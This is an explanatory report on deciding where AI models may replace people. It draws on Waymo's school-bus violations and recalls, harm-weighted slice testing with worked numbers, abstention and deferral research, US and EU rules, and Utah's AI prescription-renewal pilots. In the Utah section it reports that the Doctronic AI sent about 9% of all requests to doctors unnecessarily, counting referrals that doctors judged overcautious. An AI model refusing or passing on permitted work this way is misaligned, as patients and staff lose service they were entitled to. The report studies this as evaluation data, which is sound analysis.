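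### Waymo and stopped school buses

A car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone doesn't appear in crash data. American drivers must generally stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be about to cross the road.

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta failed to stay stopped for a school bus, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. A local television station showed video of the incident, as Wessling (2025) recounts in *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures*. In October, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened an investigation.

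The Atlanta case prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to search footage from its bus cameras. The district found violations by Waymo cars that none of its bus drivers had reported, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. A district without cameras could have had similar violations without knowing.

Waymo told the district on 5 November that it had updated its software to resolve the issue. The district replied on 20 November with Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code* (2025), a letter that counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo's assurance. In one, the car drove past a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Waymo refused the district's demand that it stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning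 and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles. The remedy was a software update that it had already installed between 5 and 17 November, according to The Washington Times (2025). Waymo said that a car yielding to a bus could classify itself as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to get out of the way. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of automated vehicles for about 30 years, writes in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that this doesn't match the videos, because many of the cars never visibly stopped or even slowed.

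The next violation that investigators described in detail involved a human mistake. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo approached a stopped bus in Austin from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a query to Waymo's remote assistance staff about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past with the stop arms still out. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), adds that five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus.

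Austin had recorded 25 violations by 10 February. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the defect, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency had identified came after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

This means that the update didn't stop the behaviour, though it may still have made it less common. The faulty software was in use for about three months before the update was complete, and nearly a year passed between the update's completion and the query, so most of the incidents could have come after the fix even if they had become much rarer. NHTSA also keeps the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny points out in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), so outsiders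 can't calculate a rate for either period.

Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées aux autobus scolaires*). If so, something probably improved. Austin's count rose by six between 20 November and 10 February, or about one every week and a half of term. At that pace, there would have been about a dozen more violations in the school weeks between the end of March and the query. But a citation requires a camera and a police officer who confirms the violation, and Waymo didn't say in its statement whether its cars now meet fewer buses.

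### Whether Waymo was worse than people

School Transportation News' *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses* counts about 8,000 illegal passes of school buses by human drivers in Austin between mid-August and 10 February, compared with Waymo's 25. These totals are weak evidence of who drives better, because there are vastly more human drivers than Waymo cars.

The article therefore also compares violations per vehicle. Greater Austin has 2.1 million vehicles and just over 100 Waymos. There was one violation for every 263 ordinary vehicles and one for every four Waymos, so Waymo's rate was about 65 times higher. Koopman uses a Waymo fleet of 200 and a smaller area, and gets rates of about 12 violations per 100 vehicles for Waymo and 1 per 100 for human drivers. The gap shrinks from 65-fold to 12-fold only because the two sources count vehicles differently.

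Both versions also count a taxi that works most of the day the same as a car that is parked most of the day. Counting per mile would be better, but miles on a highway at midnight involve no school buses. The right denominator is the number of times a vehicle came upon a stopped school bus with its signals on and was legally required to stop.

In the published counts, people had 320 violations for each one by Waymo. The two would have the same violation rate per encounter if people met stopped buses 320 times as often as Waymos did. If people met them more often than that, Waymo did worse.

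To do no worse than human drivers per stopped bus, each Waymo would have had to meet stopped buses about 65 times as often as the average vehicle by the article's vehicle counts, or about 12 times as often by Koopman's. A robotaxi drives much more than a private car, and many of the 2.1 million vehicles belong to people who rarely enter the school district. Twelve times as often is therefore conceivable, but 65 times is hard to believe. The evidence leans towards Waymo having been worse than people in this part of the task, but not strongly enough for a verdict of "shown worse".

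Koopman also argues that people learn from citations, whereas Waymo's cars kept repeating the offence. The district's police say that about 98% of people cited for passing a bus in the autumn semester didn't get a second citation. That is poor evidence of learning, because only about 1% of vehicles get a citation in a semester, so hardly any driver would get two even if nobody learned from the first. The case against Waymo is stronger without the comparison with people, because the company knew about the fault and its cars kept making the same mistake after the update.

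According to Education Week (2026), Waymo says that its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week and do better than human drivers. The comparison requires an encounter count, but this one isn't specific to Austin, and there is no matching count for human drivers. Nobody can calculate a violation rate from it without also knowing how many of the buses had stopped with their signals on.

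The missing data would not be hard to collect. Someone could use the bus cameras to measure how often human drivers break the law, by taking a random sample of stops and counting every vehicle that had to stop, including those that did. Waymo could extract its own encounters from its logs. A better comparison would use every stop where both a Waymo and other cars were present, since they would face the same bus, road and traffic. It would have to include the stops where the Waymo obeyed the law. Five human drivers passed the bus on 12 January, but that stop isn't representative, because investigators looked at it only after a Waymo passed the bus too.

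Waymo could make a convincing case with 3,000 school bus encounters and no violations. By the rule of three, that record would show that its failure rate is probably below 0.1%, and a fleet with thousands of encounters a week should reach that number quickly. Waymo should count only encounters since the latest software change and record how dangerous each violation was, because creeping past an empty pavement is much less serious than driving past a child in the road.

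### The dispute over bus hours

Waymo refused to suspend service, citing in a statement that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes injuring pedestrians than the human benchmark. FOX 7 Austin published the statement in *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. The hub's current figures are slightly better, at seven crashes against 93 for the benchmark. If human drivers took over a million of Waymo's miles, they would cause about 0.3 more of these crashes, so suspending service for eight hours each school day could itself lead to injuries.

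That calculation assumes that Waymo's overall advantage with pedestrians also holds near school buses and during the hours they run. But the pedestrian figure averages over every street and time of day, and the school bus violations are direct evidence of a weakness in one of the situations it covers. No one had reported a child hurt in these violations, but 25 violations without a reported injury aren't enough to show that the risk is small, since most human drivers who pass a bus illegally don't hit anyone either. In a separate incident in January 2026, a Waymo struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

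Koopman argues that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful, competent human driver in each specific situation, a stricter standard than beating people on average. Until Waymo can meet this standard near school buses, he wants the company to treat driving near them as outside its *operational design domain*, the set of conditions in which its cars are supposed to work. Waymo could stop operating during bus hours, as the district asked, or avoid bus routes and stops during those hours. It could also have its cars treat every stopped school bus as if children were boarding.

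This is a form of routing, and it is practical here because school districts publish where and when their buses stop. Avoiding those stops would also keep more of the benefit to pedestrians than an eight-hour suspension. The district's demand was a reasonable emergency measure while children were at risk, but Waymo could have offered narrower options in reply.

### When a fix doesn't work

Waymo pools crash data from all its software versions because, it says, dividing the miles further would leave too few crashes for reliable comparisons. Pooling is sensible for measuring the service's overall record, but it can hide a weakness introduced by an update. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the December recall covered software from the 20 August 2025 release onwards, so the fault may have been new that month. Koopman also points out that Waymo drove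 most of its miles on other versions, so those miles are weaker evidence about the current one.

Waymo has had similar trouble with roadworks. In June 2026, it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several drove past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Its cars had eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company withdrew from freeways nationwide.

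The recall that followed covered all 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways, the kind of restriction Koopman had wanted around school buses. The closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries and happened on freeways, so Waymo's crash comparison would not have revealed them. The other recall that day concerned cars that didn't stay stopped when police officers signalled them to.

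After a fix, an evaluator should treat the slice as undetermined until the new version has encountered enough new cases. If the old software failed in one encounter out of 200, the new version would need about 600 encounters in a row without a failure to show that it is probably better. Those encounters also have to include the remote staff. On 12 January the car stopped and sent them the right question, so a better bus detector would have helped only by making the question unnecessary.

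## Criteria for deciding where a model may replace people

In the dispute over school bus hours, Waymo relied on its cars' better average and the Austin school district on one dangerous weakness, so they were applying different rules for when a model may do people's work. In the notation used earlier, slice k holds a share wₖ of the cases, and aₖ is the model's accuracy there minus people's. The main candidate rules are:

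- *Better on average.* The model takes over the whole domain if w₁a₁ + … + w_K a_K is above zero.
- *No worse in any named slice.* The model takes over if, in every slice, the whole confidence interval for aₖ lies above −δ, where δ is a single margin.
- *Margins scaled to harm.* The test is the same, but each slice has its own margin, δₖ = B / cₖ. Here cₖ is the harm that one error does in the slice, and B is the extra harm per case that the evaluator will tolerate.
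- *Routing.* The model handles only the slices where it has passed its test, and people handle the rest.

### A worked example with three slices

Suppose a clinic handles 10,000 requests a year to renew prescriptions. An error means renewing a drug the patient should no longer take, or refusing one that is still appropriate. One unit of harm is about as bad as waiting a few extra days for a safe drug. The most dangerous requests come from patients whose health has changed since the last prescription, for example because their kidneys have begun to fail.

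| Request | Number | Harm per error | People's error rate | Model's error rate | Harm, people | Harm, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk drug, health unchanged | 8,000 | 1 | 6% | 2% | 480 | 160 |
| Higher-risk drug, health unchanged | 1,500 | 5 | 8% | 6% | 600 | 450 |
| Health has changed | 500 | 50 | 4% | 12% | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| All | 10,000 | – | 6.2% | 3.1% | 2,080 | 3,610 |

The model makes half as many errors as people, so it passes the average test, but it would do 74% more harm. With the same 5-point margin for every group, it fails because it is 8 points behind people on patients whose health has changed. With a 10-point margin it would pass, even though its performance on those patients alone would add 2,000 units of harm.

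If the clinic tolerates 0.05 units of extra harm per case, the harm-scaled margins are 5 points, 1 point and 0.1 points. The 0.1-point margin is almost impossible to test if the model and people perform equally well. Even if they disagreed on only 4% of cases, it would take about 150,000 cases to show that their performance differs by less than 0.1 points. A model that was really 2 points better than people could pass with fewer than 1,000 cases. So in the most dangerous slices, scaling the margin to the harm effectively requires the model to be clearly better than people.

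### When routing stops paying

If the clinic could identify every patient whose health had changed, it would send their 500 requests to people and the rest to the model. The harm would be 160 + 450 + 1,000 = 1,610 units, 23% less than with people alone. But the clinic has to rely on a questionnaire, which misses changes that patients forget to report.

Suppose the questionnaire sends a share r of each slice to the wrong place. Patients whose health has changed then add 2,000r units of harm, because the model handles some of them. The other two slices add 320r and 150r, because people handle some requests that the model does better. The total is

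harm = 1,610 + 2,470r.

This equals the all-human service's 2,080 units when r is 470/2,470, or 19%. In general, the break-even rate is G / (G + L), where G is the harm avoided by giving the model the slices it is good at, and L is the harm added by giving it the slices it is bad at. This formula applies when the best alternative to routing is to use people alone.

Missing a changed patient does much more harm than sending another patient to a person unnecessarily, so the questionnaire should send too many patients to people rather than too few. If it misroutes 10% of every slice, the harm is 1,857 units. A more cautious questionnaire that missed only 2% of the changed patients but sent 30% of the others to people unnecessarily would reduce the harm to 1,791 units, though it would take more staff time.

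The 19% break-even rate is probably too high, because it assumes that the misrouted patients are typical of their slice. A patient who doesn't mention a new illness on the questionnaire may not mention it to the model either. If the model gets 30% of these patients wrong and a doctor with access to their records would still get only 4% wrong, the break-even rate falls to about 7%. An evaluator should therefore test the model on cases that the router actually misroutes.

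The harm figures are judgements, and the choice between people and the model can depend on them. If an error on a changed patient counted as less than about 12 units of harm instead of 50, using the model for everything would do less harm than using people for everything. Perfect routing would do less harm than either, whatever the figures, so an evaluator who is unsure about them has more reason to invest in a good router.

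### What to do with a slice that hasn't passed

The developer can exclude the slice from the product's *intended use*, the official description of what the product is for and which patients it covers. Liu and colleagues point out that the developer writes this description but the hospital has to decide whether its patients fit it. Exclusion protects patients only if something stops the excluded cases from reaching the model, and someone still has to provide the service to those patients.

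Keeping people on the part of a task where they outperform the model can cost more than the number of cases suggests. A hospital that needs radiologists for only 5% of its scans still has to pay to have one available at night. Radiologists who see few scans may also get out of practice.

A separate threshold for a slice, tested on new cases, can help when the model ranks the cases in that slice well but scores them too low or too high, as happened on some mammography machines. It won't help if the model can't tell sick patients from healthy ones in that slice.

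For an undetermined slice, the easiest next step is often to run the model silently while people keep making the decisions. This puts no patient at risk from the model and records both the model's and people's answers on the same cases. People shouldn't see the model's answer before giving their own, because their agreement with it would then partly reflect its influence.

### Abstention and deferral

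A model can also hand over individual cases to people through *selective classification*, answering only when its confidence is above a threshold. This needs no list of slices, so it could catch difficult cases that nobody had thought of. But it fails when a model is confidently wrong, as the chatbots in the psychiatric triage test were on every emergency they missed.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) tested abstention on five datasets of images and text in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. Abstaining raised average accuracy but often widened the gaps between groups, and in some groups the model became less accurate on the cases it still answered. They proved that, under certain assumptions about how confidence is distributed, abstaining raises accuracy in a group if the model was already right on more than half of that group's cases, and lowers it if the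 model was right on fewer than half.

To see why, suppose that a model has learned to recognise a collapsed lung by the chest drain. It sees 900 patients for whom this shortcut works and 100 for whom it doesn't:

| Patients | Right on all cases | Confident cases | Right on confident cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut works | 819 of 900 (91%) | 700 | 679 (97%) |
| Shortcut fails | 45 of 100 (45%) | 50 | 20 (40%) |
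| All | 864 of 1,000 (86%) | 750 | 699 (93%) |

Abstaining on uncertain cases raises the model's overall accuracy by 7 points but widens the gap between the groups from 46 points to 57. The smaller group still benefits somewhat, because people now handle half of it. If they are right 90% of the time, the model and people together get 65 of the group's 100 patients right, compared with 45 for the model alone. But people working without the model would have got 90 right, so the model still shouldn't handle those patients.

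Jones and colleagues found that abstention improved results in every group when they used models trained to be about equally accurate across groups. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency*, trained models so that a given confidence score would mean the same thing in every group, and proved that abstaining then helps all of them. Both methods require knowing the groups during training, so neither solves the problem of hidden slices.

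A model's confidence also doesn't show how accurate people would be on the same case. A model with 70% confidence should keep a case if people would be right only 60% of the time, and one with 95% confidence should hand it over if people would be right 99% of the time. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) develops *learning to defer*, in which a system learns from both past human answers and the correct answers, and passes a case to a person when it predicts the person will do better.

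Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to medical images in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*. Their system, CoDoC, leaves the diagnostic model unchanged and learns which of its scores to trust. On past British mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading with arbitration and cut clinicians' workload by 66%, without missing a larger share of cancers. These results are also averages. A deferral rule can't learn that people do better in a slice if its training data includes few human answers there, so it needs to be tested on each slice like any other model.

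### What American and European regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has no general rule that an AI device must match clinicians on every subset of cases. Its main advice is a draft from January 2025, which recommends that developers report performance in subgroups of patients as well as overall. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes the draft as covering a product's whole life. *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026) still treated it as a draft in May 2026. An FDA agenda puts the final version on the agency's B-list, for guidance it will publish if resources permit. Even the final version would not be legally binding.

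Liu and colleagues quote older advice on approvals that the label should describe the intended patients and any differences related to sex or ethnicity. Buyers can then learn that a system performs poorly for some group and act on it, but the advice doesn't include a minimum level of performance.

For systems it classes as high-risk, the European Union's AI Act requires technical documentation to give the expected overall accuracy and the accuracy for the specific people or groups on whom the system is meant to be used. The instructions for users must also cover performance for such groups where appropriate. Neither duty requires a comparison with human performance, so a developer could meet both while documenting that its system is worse than people for one group. The duties also apply only to groups of people, not to slices such as subtle fractures or images from one make of scanner.

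These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has come closer than either to setting a pass mark for each part of the task. The state can suspend a rule for one company while that company tests a product, and in October 2025 it signed an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The AI can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

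Accounts of the terms differ. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the version both sides signed, required doctors to check every renewal for the first 250 patients in total before it went to a pharmacy. They would then check every decision for the next 1,000 patients after the fact, and later 5–10% of renewals each month. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported in January that the requirement was 250 prescriptions in each drug class, but in March the commentary *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) gave it as 250 patients.

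According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state has changed the agreement so that each group of medications moves to the second phase separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. The state has also removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills.

The change matters because the original list had 192 drugs in nine classes, and only five of those drugs prevent blood clots. If patients had requested every drug equally often, six or seven of the first 250 requests would have been for those five. These drugs can cause fatal bleeding, so six or seven successful renewals would have been very weak grounds for removing the doctor.

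Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the rest, the doctor wanted more information, such as a lab result. A second doctor reviewed these cases and usually agreed with the AI, so at least one doctor had approved 97% of the recommendations. The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor, because only the cases where the first doctor didn't agree with the AI got a second opinion.

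The AI passed the other 28% of cases to a doctor, who judged 31% of these referrals overcautious. Unnecessary referrals therefore made up about 9% of all requests. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state's office welcoming the caution, and the reasoning in the worked example supports that view. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more requests. This new operating point would need testing in each group of drugs.

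These results come from Doctronic's own doctors and are averages over all the drugs. They measure agreement with doctors, not whether the AI makes fewer mistakes than doctors. According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical board, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with one another. This suggests that the AI works at about their level on average, but two doctors can agree on a renewal that harms the patient. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit.

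The original agreement named its benchmarks without giving numbers, but later pilots set numerical thresholds. Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Patients who are pregnant or have suicidal thoughts or signs of mania go straight to a clinician. Pilots in which an AI also makes a diagnosis, such as one for mild acne, need at least 95% agreement and no missed *hard stops*, which are conditions that must always end the automatic process.

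To score above 98% on 250 requests, Legion can have at most four disagreements. Even with four, its true disagreement rate could be about 4%. Doctronic, at 91%, would have failed this test, though Legion's narrower task may be easier. Doctors may also agree with one another less than 98% of the time, so a good system could fail because of ordinary differences of opinion. Comparing the AI's disagreements with those between two doctors, and rating how dangerous each one is, would avoid this problem.

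In April 2026, Utah's medical board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The state refused, noting that a doctor was still reviewing every refill (Utah Department of Commerce, *Medical Board Doctronic Response*, 2026). In October it approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and drugs without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, 2026).

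### The dispute over a better average

People who defend judging a model by its average performance point to what is lost by waiting. Suppose a model's lead over people ranges evenly from −10 points in the part of the task where it is weakest to +30 where it is strongest, and rises by 5 points a year in every part. A rule that the model must at least match people in every part would delay its use for two years, although it is already 10 points ahead on average. In *On Jaggedness*, Coey (2026) argues that worst-case tests are misleading because a very jagged system is far better than people elsewhere by the time it matches them where it is weakest, so waiting until then is "closer to the opposite of caution".

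The existing service also harms people. A reader commenting on Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* asked whether it isn't worth accepting robotaxis that are less safe in a few rare situations if they lead to far fewer deaths. The people whose lives the change would save can't campaign for it, because nobody knows who they are.

The opposing argument is that an average lets one group's gains offset another group's losses. If a new screening system saves 100 lives among most women but leads to 20 more deaths among women with an unusual kind of breast tissue, it saves 80 more lives overall, but those 20 women would have lived under the old service. Liu and colleagues treat this as a matter of *distributive justice*, the fair sharing of benefits and harms, and suggest compensating measures for groups that a system serves badly.

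Whether a better average justifies replacing people depends largely on whether the same people always lose. Nearly everyone who travels in a city uses both busy junctions and quiet streets. If a robotaxi is much safer than a human driver at junctions and slightly less safe on quiet streets, most people are safer over a year and have reason to accept it. But if a breast-screening system is worse than people at reading an unusual type of tissue, a woman with that tissue is worse off at every screening, so the system's better average is no reason for her to accept it.

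The argument from delay is also weaker than it looks, because it assumes the model must be used everywhere or nowhere. Coey's essay shows why this matters by treating a job's output as the product of how well each of its tasks is done. If people score 0.9 on each of three tasks, the output is 0.73. A model that scores 0.99 on two and 0.5 on the third produces 0.49. Giving the third task to people and the other two to the model produces 0.88. When the work is easy to split, the model's uneven performance does little harm, and people can use it without waiting for its weakest skill to improve.

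Coey accepts that some jobs can't be divided so easily between a model and a person, and that worst-case performance matters more when one failure can be catastrophic. A robotaxi can't hand control to a person in the second before a crash. Where routing is impossible, the two sides do disagree, and the average seems a reasonable guide if the risks fall on much the same people and the errors are similarly serious. The case for requiring the model to perform adequately in a particular slice is stronger where a fixed group would bear the losses or the errors are irreversible. In most of the medical examples, a service can route at least some of the cases, so keeping the model out of one slice needn't delay its benefits elsewhere.

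### Monitoring after deployment

A model that passed its test on a slice can fail there later. A monitoring *trigger* is a result, fixed in advance, that obliges the service to investigate or to stop. Suppose a model has a 2% error rate in a slice with 200 cases a month, or about four errors a month. If nine or more errors in a month trigger an investigation, about 2% of months will produce a false alarm. If the error rate doubles, the trigger will go off in about 41% of months, so the service would usually notice within a few months. With 20 such slices, the service would get about five false alarms a year, which is manageable if it responds by reviewing the cases rather than shutting everything down.

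An evaluator learns little about small groups of cases from random spot checks. If a service handles 1,000 prescription renewals a month, 2% of them for drugs that prevent clots, a 10% sample will include about two of those. It would be better to check every renewal in the groups where mistakes are dangerous and only a sample of the rest.

Errors often go unnoticed for months, so the service also needs triggers it can measure immediately. These include the share of cases the model flags or declines to answer in each slice, changes in the mix of cases, and the arrival of a new scanner or drug. A single severe event can justify a stop. In Utah's diagnostic pilots, a company must report such an event within 24 hours, and doctors go back to reviewing every case.

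Someone must have the authority to act on a trigger. Koopman asks whether people outside the company should take part in the decision to stand down, and suggests giving robotaxis penalty points like the ones that lead to human drivers losing their licences. Liu and colleagues want developers and hospitals to share the monitoring.

### What to retest after an update

An update can invalidate the evidence for any part of a task, as one may have done for how Waymo's cars handle school buses. Stanford professor Michelle Mello, quoted in TechTarget, warns of "scope creep" in Utah, where a company could make large changes to a tool after its approval with much less scrutiny than it first faced.

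The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final, unlike the lifecycle draft. It sets out a procedure in which a developer describes in advance which changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what result would be good enough. If the FDA accepts the plan, the developer can make those changes without applying again each time. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some changes still need a new application. An update could make one slice worse while the average stays stable, so the plan's acceptance test should cover each dangerous slice. In the EU, a substantial modification to a high-risk system will require a new assessment once the rules for such systems apply.

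After any change to the model, its instructions or the equipment that supplies its input, an evaluator should retest the model on at least the slices where an error does severe harm and those where the old version failed. Thresholds, abstention rules and any router that relies on the model's confidence also need retesting, even if the model has become more accurate, because the new version may give the same case a different score.

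Stored cases greatly reduce the work of checking a new version of the model. If experts have already judged the old version's answers, and the new version answers differently on 60 of 2,000 stored cases, they need to review only those 60 to find out whether the change helped. But developers who tune each version until it passes the same 2,000 cases will eventually fit the model to them. The evaluator should therefore keep some cases secret and add new ones from each slice after every update. The new cases should include some that the current router sends to people, because otherwise nobody would find out when the model had become good enough to take over a slice that it once failed.
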